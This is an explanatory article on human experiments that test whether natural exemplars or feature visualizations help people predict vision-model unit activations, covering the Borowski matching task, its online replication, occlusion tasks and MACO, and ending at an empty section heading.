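# Human experiments on the interpretability of units in vision models

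## What a unit is and what raters are asked to predict

A vision model is a neural network that takes an image as input and outputs something computed from it, most often a label for what the image shows. The network has layers of simple elements called units, each of which produces a number that varies with the content of the image. Researchers have long tried to describe what single units in trained networks respond to, such as curved lines or the heads of dogs. As evidence, they usually collect or generate images that strongly activate a unit, print them side by side, and leave the reader to see what they have in common.

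Since 2020, researchers have tested this kind of evidence on people. A participant studies the pictures for one unit, then predicts how the unit responds to new images. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran what they believe to be the first such experiments on the inner layers of a network. Their participants did far better than chance, and they did better with real photographs than with synthetic images. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran the test on nine models and found none easier to interpret than the oldest.

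### Units and their activations

Most of the experiments use convolutional networks. A convolutional layer holds a set of small filters. Each filter slides across the image (or, in deeper layers, the previous layer's output) and computes one number at every position. The number is higher when the local pattern matches the filter's weights more closely. The grid of numbers that one filter produces is called a channel, or feature map. GoogLeNet (also called Inception V1), the image classifier on which much of this research began, has roughly seven thousand channels.

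A grid is awkward to work with when the question is whether one image activates the unit more than another, so Borowski and colleagues reduce it to its mean. If $A_k(x)$ is the map that channel $k$ produces for image $x$, with $h$ rows and $w$ columns, the activation of the unit is

$$a_k(x) = \frac{1}{hw}\sum_{i,j} A_k(x)_{i,j}$$

A unit here is a whole channel. Some authors call this a "neuron", while others use that word for a channel at one position in the image.

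Because the activation is the mean over all positions in the map, a faint texture that fills the frame can outrank a small object that matches the filter perfectly. In a 7 by 7 map, for example, a value of 10 at one position and zero everywhere else gives an activation of about 0.2, while a value of 1 at every position gives an activation of 1.

Activations can also be negative. Convolutional networks usually pass each map through a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, but Borowski and colleagues read the values before that step. An image at the bottom of a unit's range can therefore push the activation below zero, not just fail to excite the unit. For this reason, the experiments often show people images from both ends of the range.

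### Where the pictures come from

The simpler method is to search a large set of photographs by running them through the network, recording the unit's activation for each, and sorting them by activation. Borowski and colleagues did this with the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 object classes, and took photographs from both ends of the ranking. Those from the top are called maximal natural exemplars, and those from the bottom are called minimal natural exemplars.

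Natural exemplars show what the unit does on real input, and they tend to be varied, but features in photographs often appear together. Zimmermann and colleagues give the example of a unit sensitive to feathers, whose exemplars would mostly show birds. A viewer couldn't tell from them whether the unit was responding to the feathers, the beaks or the blue sky behind.

Feature visualization is an attempt to get around this by making an image from scratch. The idea has a precedent in neuroscience, where, as Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) recount in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, experimenters look for the "preferred stimuli" that make a brain cell fire strongly. With an artificial network one can compute such a stimulus. In its usual form the objective is

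$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \big[\, a_k(x) - \lambda R(x) \,\big]$$

where $R(x)$ is a penalty on images that look unnatural in some specified way and $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. Leave the penalty aside for a moment. The procedure starts from random noise and computes the gradient of the activation with respect to the image, that is, how much the activation would change if each pixel changed slightly. It then moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the activation:

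$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\, \frac{\partial a_k(x)}{\partial x}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. Feature visualization uses the same calculus as training, but changes the image while the weights stay fixed. The human experiments started from the method in *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), which used 2,560 of these steps per image. The problem is generally non-convex, so the ascent finds a local maximum, which may not be the best possible image (*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, 2025).

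Without the penalty, the image fills with high-frequency noise that strongly activates the unit but is nearly useless to a human viewer. Researchers therefore add regularizers, which are constraints that steer the ascent towards images with more natural structure. One kind penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels, which suppresses the noise but also genuine edges. Another shifts, rotates and rescales the image slightly at every step, so that only patterns that survive small movements build up. The strongest regularizers use a second model that has learned what photographs look like. The images then become almost photorealistic, but it is no longer clear how much of the picture comes from the unit and how much from the second model. *Feature Visualization* places all of these on one scale, from unconstrained optimization to plain dataset examples.

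A single optimized image also tends to show only one of the things that activate a unit. When researchers want several images for the same unit, they usually add a diversity term to the objective to reward differences between the images in a batch.

### Units that respond to unrelated things

Diverse visualizations sometimes reveal that a unit is polysemantic, meaning that it has no single theme. The best-known case is unit 55 in layer 4e of GoogLeNet. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) report in *Zoom In* that it responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They argue that no subtle shared property explains this, since the visualizations contain whiskers and furry legs in some places and shiny car bodywork in others.

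The leading explanation is superposition: a network can store more features than it has units if it gives each feature a direction in activation space instead of a unit of its own. Write the activations of a layer with $d$ units as a vector $a$, and suppose that this vector is a sum of features, each with a strength $z_i$ and a direction $f_i$:

$$a = \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i f_i$$

The activation of unit $k$ is then $\sum_i z_i f_{i,k}$, so every feature whose direction has a nonzero $k$-th component affects the unit. If $n$ is larger than $d$, the directions cannot all be perpendicular, and there are too few units for each feature to have its own. As a result, the presence of one feature changes the measured value of another. This interference causes few problems when features are sparse, meaning that few of them are present in any one image. Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in *Toy Models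 of Superposition* (2022) by training very small networks on artificial data. When features were sparse, the networks represented more of them than they had dimensions. Olah and colleagues had already found what looks like the same thing in GoogLeNet, where one layer contains a clean car detector and the next spreads the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs. Cars and dogs rarely appear in the same photograph, so later layers can still tell them apart.

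Superposition may not fully explain polysemantic units. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adopts the superposition hypothesis but also cites work in which these units arise incidentally, from sparse regularization or neural noise rather than from a shortage of dimensions.

If features are directions, researchers can try to recover them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the activations of one layer of the vision model. It learns a large set of directions, usually many more than the layer has units, and has to rebuild each activation vector as a weighted sum of only a few of them. Each learned direction is a sparse autoencoder feature. The strength of a feature on an image is a number, so researchers can rank photographs by it and show people the top-ranked ones, as they do with a unit.

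Single units are still a meaningful thing to study. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) took a 256-unit layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and counted how many distinct human-labelled concepts its units matched. When they randomly rotated the layer's activation space, which replaces each unit with a mixture of all the units but loses no information, the count fell by 80%. So at least in that layer, the units matched human-recognizable concepts much better than arbitrary directions did.

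### From looking at pictures to predicting activations

A published feature visualization can impress a reader for reasons that have little to do with the network. Authors tend to print the units that came out well, and Borowski and colleagues repeat an older worry that these hand-picked examples may not represent the rest. *Feature Visualization* did include images of every GoogLeNet channel in an appendix, so anyone could inspect them, but inspection alone doesn't produce a score. People also chose regularizers partly because they made the results look better, so a picture can be legible because of that choice. Finally, an optimized image shows only the extreme, and whatever activates a unit to 70% of its maximum may never appear in it.

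A picture that looks clear can still lead to a wrong prediction. *Feature Visualization* describes a unit whose single optimized image shows eyes and downward-curving edges, like the top of a dog's head. A reader who saw only that image would expect the unit not to respond when no head is in view. More varied visualizations and the natural exemplars suggest that the unit responds to fur texture, and one of the exemplars is a spoon whose colour and texture resemble dog fur.

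Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that research on interpretability largely relied on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed replacing this with experiments such as forward simulation, in which a person receives an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. The test is useful because it can reveal when a visually appealing explanation leaves people unable to predict the output.

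Hase and Bansal point out in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) that forward simulation becomes trivial when the explanation reveals the output, as some methods do by printing the model's predicted probability next to the explanation. For a single unit, the equivalent mistake would be to test people on the same images used to explain it. The experiments therefore explain the unit with reference images and have participants make predictions about a separate set of query images.

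Earlier studies had applied forward simulation to a model's final decision. Borowski and colleagues applied it to the activation of a unit in the middle of the network. People can't be expected to predict an exact activation, such as 3.7, from a photograph, so the study used a two-alternative forced choice. This method comes from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures how people's judgements depend on what they see. Participants see two query images, one that activates the unit strongly and one that activates it weakly, and must pick the one they think activates it more. Their choice is checked against the network's actual activations.

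Pure guessing gives 50% correct on average, and this fixes the bottom of the scale. It also means that a participant's general readiness to say yes cannot inflate the score, as it could if the question were "does this image activate the unit?". One loophole remains, which is that something about the query images alone might give the answer away, and an experiment can check for that by running some trials with no reference images at all. (Doshi-Velez and Kim use a similar name, "binary forced choice", for a different exercise in which people choose the better of two explanations. That measures preference, and no answer is wrong.)

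Predicting a unit's response is also different from naming the unit. Bau and colleagues named units automatically by comparing the image regions where a unit was most active with regions that people had labelled by hand. A unit received the best-fitting label if the overlap exceeded 4% of the area that the two sets of regions covered together. Human raters judged whether a phrase described most of the highlighted patches, but were not asked to predict what the unit would do on a new image. A unit that responded to something outside the labelled vocabulary scored poorly, even if it responded consistently. In the forced-choice task, such a unit gets full credit as long as people can match the pictures, even if they can't describe what they matched.

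## The matching task and its first results

Borowski and colleagues released their experiments as a preprint in October 2020 and presented them at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in May 2021. Later studies reused or adapted the matching task, their version of the forced choice.

### How a trial works

The network is GoogLeNet, which has nine Inception modules. Each module splits the computation into four parallel branches: three with filters of size 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5, and one that first pools neighbouring positions. For their first experiment, Borowski and colleagues drew one channel at random from each branch of each module, 36 in all. They added nine more, picked by hand because their visualizations looked easy to interpret.

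To test a unit, such as channel 25 in the 1×1 branch of the first module, the researchers scale each ImageNet validation photograph to the same size, crop it to the centre and rank the crops by the unit's activation. Each trial uses ten photographs from each end of this ranking, nine as references and one as a query. The researchers use 20 different sets per unit so that their results depend less on particular pictures, which requires the 200 highest-ranked and the 200 lowest-ranked photographs.

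The researchers divided the 200 photographs at each end of the ranking into ten bins of 20 neighbouring ranks and gave every set one random photograph from each bin, so that every set covers the whole range. If the first set had taken ranks 1 to 10 and the second ranks 11 to 20, some participants would have seen stronger examples than others. The researchers planned to take the query image from the most extreme bin, which gives the clearest signal, and the references from the other nine.

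A bug slightly changed which photographs were used, and the researchers noticed it only after both experiments had finished. Their code moved through the ranking in steps of ten instead of twenty, so it used only 110 different photographs from each end. The weakly activating query image still came from the 20 lowest-ranked photographs, but the strongly activating one came from ranks 91 to 110 instead of the top 20. Rank 110 out of 50,000 is still in the top 0.25 per cent, so the mistake probably made the task only slightly harder than planned.

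For the synthetic condition, the researchers used the method of Olah and colleagues, with a diversity term, to optimize one batch of reference images for the unit's highest possible activation and another for its lowest. The query images are photographs in every condition, because the aim is to test whether people can predict the unit's response to real input.

The participant sits in a darkened room with their chin on a rest, 60 cm from the monitor. Nine minimal references fill the left side of the screen and nine maximal references fill the right. The two query images are in the centre, and the participant must decide which one also activates the unit strongly. Each query image has the numbers 1, 2 and 3 beside it, for "not confident", "somewhat confident" and "very confident", so one click records both the choice and the confidence. There is no time limit, but the computer records how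 long the answer takes. A green box then marks the correct image.

This feedback lets people adjust their strategy as they go, and most participants said afterwards that they had done so. They mentioned looking for colours, edges, repeated patterns, orientations and small objects.

The task requires no knowledge of neural networks. The first author told participants without a technical background that a "computer program" had favourite and non-favourite images, and asked them which of the two images in the centre would be another favourite. On their project page, Borowski and colleagues simplify the question further, asking which of the central images is more similar to those on the right.

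### Natural images against synthetic ones

Ten people familiar with convolutional networks took part in Experiment I. Each judged all 45 units three times, once with natural references, once with synthetic references and once with no references. The query images for each unit differed between conditions, so nobody could reuse an earlier answer.

Participants chose correctly in 92 ± 2% of trials with natural references (photographs) and 82 ± 4% with synthetic references. With no references, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. (The margins are two standard errors of the mean across participants.) The query images alone were therefore very little help, which rules out the loophole mentioned earlier, and both kinds of reference helped a lot. Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs only as a simple baseline for the synthetic images to beat, but participants made fewer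 than half as many mistakes with the photographs.

When participants answered correctly, they were also about 3.7 seconds faster on average with natural references, and they reported high confidence much more often. The difference in speed rules out the explanation that people were more accurate with natural references because they studied them for longer.

The advantage of natural images held across most layers and all four branches. The researchers found no clear trend with depth, although they had expected synthetic images to work best in the lower layers, where units tend to respond to simple things such as stripes and colours. If anything, units in the first and last modules were slightly harder with both kinds of reference.

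The participants were paying attention. They missed only 2 of 180 catch trials, in which one query image was an exact copy of a reference. The researchers also repeated some trials at the end of the session to see whether participants would give the same answers. Their answers were highly consistent in both conditions with references, but many participants said they remembered these trials, so this check is weaker than it looks.

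A bigger limitation is the small number of units. All ten participants judged the same 45 units, and the margins of error account only for variation between participants. The second experiment suggests that the average could change quite a lot with a different sample of units.

### Expertise, hand-picking and the number of references

Experiment II had 23 participants, 10 experts and 13 lay people, and covered 80 randomly drawn units from five of the nine modules. The researchers dropped the condition without references. Instead, participants saw either one or nine maximal references, alone or with the same number of minimal references. This gave four presentation schemes, and every participant answered 20 trials for each scheme with each kind of reference image.

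Borowski and colleagues expected experts to do better than lay participants, but they found no significant difference (p = .44, meaning that if expertise had no effect, a gap at least this large would appear in 44% of such experiments). Both groups did better with natural images. The researchers also split the experts by experience and background. Computational neuroscientists did about as well as people from machine learning, even though their field uses similar synthetic images to study brain cells in monkeys and rodents. Some of these subgroups contained only one person, so these comparisons are weak evidence. With only 23 people, even the main comparison could have missed a modest difference. Still, it gave later studies a reason to recruit lay participants, who are much easier to find in large numbers.

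Experiment I included nine hand-picked units, which help address the older worry about selective examples. Olah and colleagues had singled out most of the nine as particularly interpretable, and Borowski and colleagues chose the rest. People scored only slightly higher on these units than on random ones, whereas a clear gap would be expected if the hand-picked units were unusually easy to understand. The difference was not significant for natural references (p = .59) or for synthetic ones (p = .18), but a small effect appeared when the researchers pooled the two kinds of reference (p = .035).

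They concluded that hand-picking matters little. That seems fair for this task, though nine units is a small sample. The task also doesn't measure everything that makes a published picture persuasive, since one unit's picture can look much tidier than its neighbours' without being any easier to match to photographs.

How the images were presented mattered much more. With only one maximal reference, participants scored 73 ± 4% when it was a natural image and 64 ± 5% when it was synthetic. (The 64% is from the paper's results section; the abstract gives 65%.) With nine maximal and nine minimal references, the scores rose to 91 ± 3% for natural images and 72 ± 4% for synthetic ones. Participants scored higher with natural images in all four presentation schemes.

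The lowest of these scores matters because publications often show only one optimized image per unit. These results suggest that a reader who sees only that image would do only somewhat better than chance at predicting which of two extreme photographs activates the unit more.

The extra references also raised the score more when they were photographs (18 points) than when they were synthetic images (8 points). Borowski and colleagues don't explain the difference, but a plausible reason is that a single photograph contains many things that could have activated the unit. A second and third photograph let the viewer rule out anything the photographs don't have in common. Optimization has supposedly already removed the irrelevant content from a synthetic image, so further examples add less.

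Minimal references helped too, and three participants stressed how much they had relied on them. Participants can use them to recognize the weakly activating query image and then choose the other one.

The fullest scheme of Experiment II is the same as the one in Experiment I, so their results can be compared directly. Natural references gave almost the same score both times (92% and 91%), while the score for synthetic references fell from 82% to 72%. The use of lay participants probably did not cause the drop, since they did about as well as the experts. However, the second experiment tested different units, none of them hand-picked. The size of the advantage of natural references therefore seems to depend on which units are tested, although they scored higher in both experiments.

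### Easy units, hard units and first impressions

Borowski and colleagues had ten answers per unit and condition in Experiment I, so they could also look at single units, although they warn that the data at this level are noisy. For some units, all ten participants answered correctly with both kinds of reference. The references for these units tended to show clear object parts, such as dogs on one side and humans on the other, or clear shapes, such as round against angular. Other fairly easy units had an obvious colour or texture.

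The hardest unit for synthetic references was in the 5×5 branch of module 4d, where only four of the ten participants chose correctly, no better than guessing. With natural references, nine out of ten were right. For a unit in the last module, natural references led to four correct answers and synthetic ones to nine. A low score can therefore reflect a poor set of pictures, and the same unit may be easy to predict from a different set.

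The researchers looked through the difficult cases for common causes. Often the references were so varied that no theme stood out, as one would expect of a polysemantic unit. Sometimes there was a theme, but it didn't correspond to any familiar concept. In other cases the deciding feature was tiny, such as an eye.

The clues could also conflict. In one trial, the strongly activating query image showed a frog. The maximal synthetic references contained eyes and earthy colours, and the minimal ones contained eyes and limb-like shapes, so both sets fit a frog. Eight of ten participants still got this unit right. The researchers admit that they were often surprised by correct choices and don't know how participants made them.

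Before the main trials, participants also rated how well the synthetic images explained the photographs. Each participant saw strongly activating photographs and synthetic images for three units and moved a slider from −100 (not intuitive) to +100 (intuitive). All three units came from the hand-picked selection, so the ratings should have been about as favourable as possible. But the average was close to neutral, and participants disagreed widely about the same images.

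In Experiment II, participants gave the ratings again at the end, after many trials with feedback. The average rating rose significantly for only one of the three units. A few people found the synthetic images exhausting to work out, and four said their gut feeling was more reliable than closer analysis. Opinions of the images were thus much more mixed than the accuracy scores, which were well above chance.

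### The replication on Mechanical Turk

Researchers can't supervise hundreds of participants at a chinrest in a laboratory. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues therefore checked whether the matching task would give the same result on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, before moving to a larger experiment.

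The researchers recruited 260 people and assigned half to natural references and half to synthetic ones. They chose this number in advance to give the study an 80% chance of detecting an effect half as large as the one from the laboratory. After a worked example and two practice trials, each person answered nine main trials, one for the 3×3 branch of each module. Under rules also set in advance, the researchers excluded anyone who failed more than one of the three catch trials, always chose the same side, spent under 15 seconds on the instructions, or took less than 90 seconds or more than ten minutes overall. They then offered the excluded participants' places to new people. The replication cost $447, not counting pilot runs.

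Natural references again did better, by about twice as many percentage points as in the laboratory. The table lists this result with the earlier ones.

| Experiment | Participants | References | Natural | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment I | 10 experts in the laboratory | 9 maximal, 9 minimal | 92 ± 2% | 82 ± 4% |
| Experiment II | 23 experts and lay people in the laboratory | 9 maximal, 9 minimal | 91 ± 3% | 72 ± 4% |
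| Experiment II | the same 23 people | 1 maximal | 73 ± 4% | 64 ± 5% |
| Mechanical Turk | 260 online workers | 9 maximal, 9 minimal | 84 ± 3% | 65 ± 3% |

Both scores are lower online. Inattention probably explains some of the drop, since exclusion rules can't remove it completely. But inattention should pull both scores towards 50%, and the score for synthetic images fell more. Less practice may partly explain this larger drop. In Experiment I, every participant saw 45 units with each kind of reference and received feedback after every answer, while online participants had nine main trials and saw only one kind of reference. If people need practice to use synthetic images, nine trials may not be enough.

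With synthetic references, the online participants were less accurate than the laboratory group but faster and more confident, so they do not seem to have noticed the difficulty.

The replication makes it very unlikely that the advantage of natural images was a fluke of testing ten people in one laboratory. It can't show whether the advantage depends on the choice of units, because it used nine of the original 45. Evidence on that comes from Experiment II and from a 2023 study of nine models, in which Zimmermann and colleagues found natural exemplars more helpful for every model they tested with both kinds of image.

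### Whether natural references have an unfair advantage

In the natural condition, the references and query images are all ImageNet photographs, and the strongly activating query image comes from the top of the same activation ranking as the maximal references. In the synthetic condition, people match a photograph to references that don't look like photographs. People might therefore do better with natural references because these resemble the query images, even if they reveal nothing more about the unit.

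Borowski and colleagues raise this objection themselves and give two replies. First, explanations of networks are mainly supposed to tell us how units behave on natural inputs, so natural query images are the right test, and an explanation that resembles them has a legitimate advantage. Second, supporters of feature visualization often argue that it can show more precisely what a unit is sensitive to because the optimization isn't limited to natural images. If so, the extra precision should have helped people predict the unit's responses, but feature visualizations helped them less than a few photographs did.

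These replies are convincing if the goal is to predict a unit's responses to ordinary photographs, but they don't show that people who saw natural references understood the unit correctly. The exemplars for the feather unit from the previous section mostly show birds, so the strongly activating query image will probably show a bird too. A participant who thinks the unit detects beaks will choose the bird and score a point. A participant who saw a synthetic image of only feathers would have learned something more accurate, but would not score higher for it. Distinguishing feather detection from beak detection requires query images in which only one of the two is visible. The occlusion task applies this idea by offering two copies of one photograph with different regions covered.

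Besides differing in style, the synthetic images activated their units about ten times as strongly as the natural exemplars did. Borowski and colleagues tried to remove this difference by stopping the optimization once an image reached the activation level of the photographs. The resulting images looked no more natural than before, had much weaker colour contrast and hardly resembled meaningful features. Matching the activations would therefore have meant showing people worse images, at least with this method.

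All of these results come from a single visualization method with its published settings, and the researchers leave open whether another method would do better. Borowski's later summary, which covers the occlusion experiments as well as the matching task, is more cautious than the title of the 2020 paper. She writes in the abstract of her dissertation, *Toward Understanding Visual Perception in Machines with Human Psychophysics* (2022), that natural samples are also useful and "sometimes" more useful than feature visualizations.

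### Why the scores are an upper bound

Nearly every choice in the design makes the task easier. The query images come from opposite extremes of the unit's range, the screen shows up to 18 references, and participants have unlimited time and learn the right answer after each trial. Borowski and colleagues made these choices to estimate the most that the images could help.

This makes low scores more informative than high ones. If people can't tell which of two extreme photographs a unit prefers, even with this much help, there is little reason to think the same pictures would help them with ordinary photographs. A high score doesn't show that the pictures would help with ordinary photographs either, because for any one unit, more than 99% of the validation photographs never appeared in a trial, including all those that activate the unit moderately. Someone might recognize the strongest examples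 of a feature and still not know whether a faint or partial version would activate the unit. The researchers also caution that their synthetic images may not be as useful for less extreme query images.

The bound is also approximate. Borowski and colleagues point out that one could tune the optimization separately for each layer, tell participants where in the network the unit sits, or show synthetic and natural references together, any of which might raise the scores. So 82% is roughly the best people managed with this method under favourable conditions.

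The bound also does not apply to the gap between natural and synthetic references. Participants already scored 92% with natural references in Experiment I, which left little room for improvement, so the easy query images may have made the two kinds of reference look more alike than they are. Harder query images could widen the gap, or shrink it by bringing both scores closer to chance.

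## Tests of whether synthetic images show what causes an activation

The main argument for synthetic images is that they show what causes a unit to activate. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote in *Feature Visualization* that "optimization isolates the causes of behavior from mere correlations." The matching task can't test this claim because people can pick the right photograph for the wrong reason, as with the feather unit. Someone could therefore accept every result of the task and still prefer synthetic images.

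Comments from reviewers and audiences on the first study led Zimmermann and colleagues to design a test of whether synthetic images show people what causes a unit's activation. They reasoned that a person who understands the cause should be able to predict how a change to an image would affect the activation. For example, if a unit responds to dogs' heads, covering the head in a photograph should lower the activation sharply, while covering the grass should barely change it. Doshi-Velez and Kim had proposed a more open version of this task, in which people say what would have to change for a model to give a different output. Zimmermann and colleagues simplified it to a choice between two changes so that they could test hundreds of people.

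### The occlusion task

The researchers again used GoogLeNet. They took 18 of the 45 units from the first laboratory experiment, one from the 3×3 branch and one from the pooling branch of each Inception module. They ran about 600,000 ImageNet training photographs through the network and ranked them by each unit's activation. The highest-ranked photographs became query images, and the next highest became natural references.

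Next they covered part of each query photograph with a square of 90 by 90 pixels, filled with the average colour of the pixels underneath. The square's side is 40% of the image's side, so it hides about 16% of the picture. Write $x_p$ for photograph $x$ with the square at position $p$. The researchers computed the activation for every possible position and kept two of them:

$$p_{\text{low}} = \arg\min_p a_k(x_p), \qquad p_{\text{high}} = \arg\max_p a_k(x_p)$$

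The participant sees both copies of the photograph and has to pick the one that activates the unit more, which is always the copy with the square at $p_{\text{high}}$. To choose correctly for the right reason, they must find what the reference images have in common and decide which copy still shows it. The instructions describe images that a machine "favors" and don't mention units or activations.

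Each participant saw one of five kinds of reference:

- **Synthetic:** nine feature visualizations, made with the 2017 method and its diversity term.
- **Natural:** nine strongly activating photographs.
- **Mixed:** five photographs and four feature visualizations.
- **Blurred:** the nine photographs with everything out of focus except one square, placed where it keeps the activation highest.
- **None:** no references at all.

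There were no minimal references in any condition, so participants had to do without a clue that had helped people in the matching task.

Fifty Mechanical Turk workers completed each condition. They repeated blocks of four practice trials until they got a whole block right, then answered 18 main trials without feedback. Workers without references were exempt from the practice requirement because they had nothing to learn the answers from. The two first authors also answered all 180 different trials in every condition. The researchers treated these two people's scores as an estimate of the best people could do, because they had designed the task and were certainly paying attention.

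A covered photograph is not quite a natural image, so the network might process it in an unusual way. To check this, the researchers compared the network's five most likely labels before and after covering, and the two sets overlapped for 97.8% of the images. This is a fairly lenient test, but it makes a general breakdown in the network's processing unlikely. They also found that the references rarely had the same ImageNet label as the query photograph, so participants could not solve the task just by recognizing the object class.

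### Every kind of reference helped a little

With synthetic references, the online participants chose correctly in 67 ± 4% of trials, according to the paper's results section (the abstract gives 68 ± 4%). With the other three kinds of reference, they scored between 66 ± 3% and 67 ± 5%. With no references, they scored 60 ± 3%, the only condition that differed significantly from the rest. The two authors did only 1 to 6% better than the online participants, so carelessness can't be the main reason for the participants' low scores.

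People given synthetic references did not do clearly better than people given photographs, as they should have if synthetic images isolated causes and photographs didn't. The margins of error allow a real difference of about five points in either direction, so the experiment can't rule out a small advantage for synthetic images, but it does rule out a large one for these units and this method.

The natural references did not do better either, although they had led by 19 points in the online version of the matching task. This would be expected if much of that lead came from content that merely accompanies the feature, since such content helps people pick out a bird but not decide which part of the bird matters. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two tasks also differ in other ways, including the minimal references and some of the units.

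The blurred references are perhaps the most informative because they mark the region of each photograph that matters most to the unit, which photographs alone supposedly don't show. If viewers of natural exemplars failed mainly because they couldn't tell which region was responsible, marking it should have raised their scores, but it made no measurable difference. Blurring also removes context that might help people recognize what is in the sharp square, so the two effects may have cancelled out. Still, the result suggests that ambiguity about the region was not the main obstacle.

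### How to score 63% without references

Unlike in the matching task, participants could infer quite a lot about the answer from the query images alone. The square at $p_{\text{low}}$ often covers something prominent and the one at $p_{\text{high}}$ something dull, which a participant can notice without knowing anything about the unit.

Zimmermann and colleagues tested how well four simple rules would do. The first picks the copy whose square is farther from the centre. The second picks the copy whose square hides pixels with less variation, such as a patch of blue sky. The third picks the copy whose square hides the less eye-catching region, according to a model of where people look. The fourth picks the copy whose square hides less of the most prominent object, which three of the authors judged by eye.

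The variation rule and the object rule both reached 63%. A person who had never seen a reference image could therefore score within about four points of people who had studied nine, by always choosing to leave the busier region uncovered. If the three authors vote on each trial, the object rule's expected score rises to 70 ± 2%, above the average of the online participants in every condition. This comparison somewhat favors the rule, since a vote averages out individual mistakes. In about a third of the trials, the authors saw no clear main object or disagreed about it, and they filled in those answers at random.

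The participants' choices matched the eye-catching rule more closely than the other rules that the researchers could compare trial by trial, so some people may have relied on general impressions of the photograph even when they had references to study. Having references improved performance by only about seven points, which leaves little room to detect differences between kinds of reference.

### Difficult units and the limits of a square

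Average scores varied widely between units. People did best on a unit in the pooling branch of the eighth module, whose references and query photographs seem to share a yellow-and-black pattern. On most units they scored near the overall average or just above chance, but on one unit in the pooling branch of the second module they scored clearly below chance. A score below chance means that people had settled on a wrong idea about the unit, or that the usual rules of thumb led to wrong answers.

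The kind of reference mattered less than the unit. The particular photograph also mattered, partly because covering it sometimes had little effect on the network. The researchers measured this effect as the difference between the two copies relative to the original activation:

$$\Delta = \frac{a_k(x_{p_{\text{high}}}) - a_k(x_{p_{\text{low}}})}{a_k(x)}$$

If a photograph produces an activation of 10 in a unit and the two copies produce 9 and 3, then $\Delta$ is 0.6. If the copies produce 9 and 8, $\Delta$ is 0.1, and the participant has to detect a difference that hardly affects the unit. $\Delta$ varied widely, even though every query photograph came from the top of the ranking. Accuracy tended to rise with $\Delta$, more strongly in the pooling branch than in the 3×3 branch.

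A square of fixed size can't suit every feature, as Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge. If a unit responds to a texture that fills the frame, hiding a sixth of the texture changes the activation only slightly wherever the square goes, because the activation is an average over positions. If the unit responds to an eye, the square hides much of the face along with the eye, so a participant who wrongly believes the unit detects snouts will often still choose the right copy.

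The size of the patch weakens the test where synthetic images should be most useful. They might show whether a unit responds to a dog's eye or to the whole face, but a patch this large often can't separate the two. The occlusion task therefore gives good evidence that synthetic images don't help people much to find the important region of a photograph, but not on whether they help people distinguish finer features inside that region. Testing that would take smaller or better-shaped interventions, which the researchers leave to future work.

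### A newer method tested on class units

The synthetic images in these experiments all came from the 2017 method, so images from a better method might do better. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) proposed such a method, MACO, in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*. They observed that the older method fills its images with high-frequency patterns on newer and deeper networks, no matter how many regularizing transformations one adds.

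MACO works on the Fourier spectrum of the image, which describes a picture as a sum of waves. Each wave has a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its crests fall). People recognize objects mainly from the phases. Fel and colleagues therefore fix the magnitudes $r$ at their average over natural photographs and let gradient ascent change only the phases $\varphi$:

$$x^* = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\!\left(r e^{i\varphi^*}\right), \qquad \varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\!\left[a_k\!\left(\tau\!\left(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\right)\right)\right]$$

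Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the spectrum back into an image, and $\tau$ is a random crop with added noise. Natural photographs contain little high-frequency energy, so the optimized image can't contain much either. An optional mask fades out the areas that received the weakest gradients during optimization.

Fel and colleagues then ran their own version of the occlusion task. They recruited 191 people through the recruitment site Prolific and assigned each to one of four conditions: images from the 2017 method, MACO images with the mask, MACO images without it, or no images. Each person completed 57 trials, which covered 19 object classes in each of three networks. VGG16 and ResNet50 are convolutional networks, and the third is a vision transformer (ViT), which splits the image into patches and relates them to each other. The units came from the output layer, so each represented a class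 such as "peacock" or "broccoli".

In a pilot with 42 people, the researchers placed the squares in the original way. Participants who saw no reference images were right in 83% of trials, because the square at $p_{\text{high}}$ often landed on the background. For the main study, the researchers moved that square onto a different object in the photograph or a different part of the same object. The pilot also supports the explanation above for why Zimmermann and colleagues' participants did better than chance without references.

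Compared with seeing no images, MACO images multiplied the odds of a correct answer (the ratio of correct to incorrect answers) by about 2.0 with the mask and 2.5 without it. A person who would otherwise be right 60% of the time would be right 75% or 79% of the time, respectively. Compared with images from the 2017 method, MACO images multiplied the odds by about 1.5 and 1.9, respectively. Images from the 2017 method were not significantly better than no images. The mask made no significant difference. The transformer was harder to predict than either convolutional network.

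This is the best human evidence that a change of method can make synthetic images more useful. It warrants some caution because Fel and colleagues excluded 17 people for scoring significantly below chance, which left 174. Images can mislead people into answering consistently wrongly in this task, so the exclusion removes some of the people who were misled and favours whichever condition misled the most.

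More importantly, the study had no condition with photographs, so it can't show whether MACO images are better than natural exemplars or even as good. Class units are also an easier case than the hidden units in the earlier experiments, because each is trained to respond to one named class. A participant who recognizes a peacock in the visualization only has to choose the copy in which the peacock is easier to see. A hidden unit has no such label and may respond to a curve, an unnamed texture, or several unrelated things. Fel and colleagues warn that a realistic image doesn't necessarily explain the network well.

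### Hidden units and the 2026 pilot

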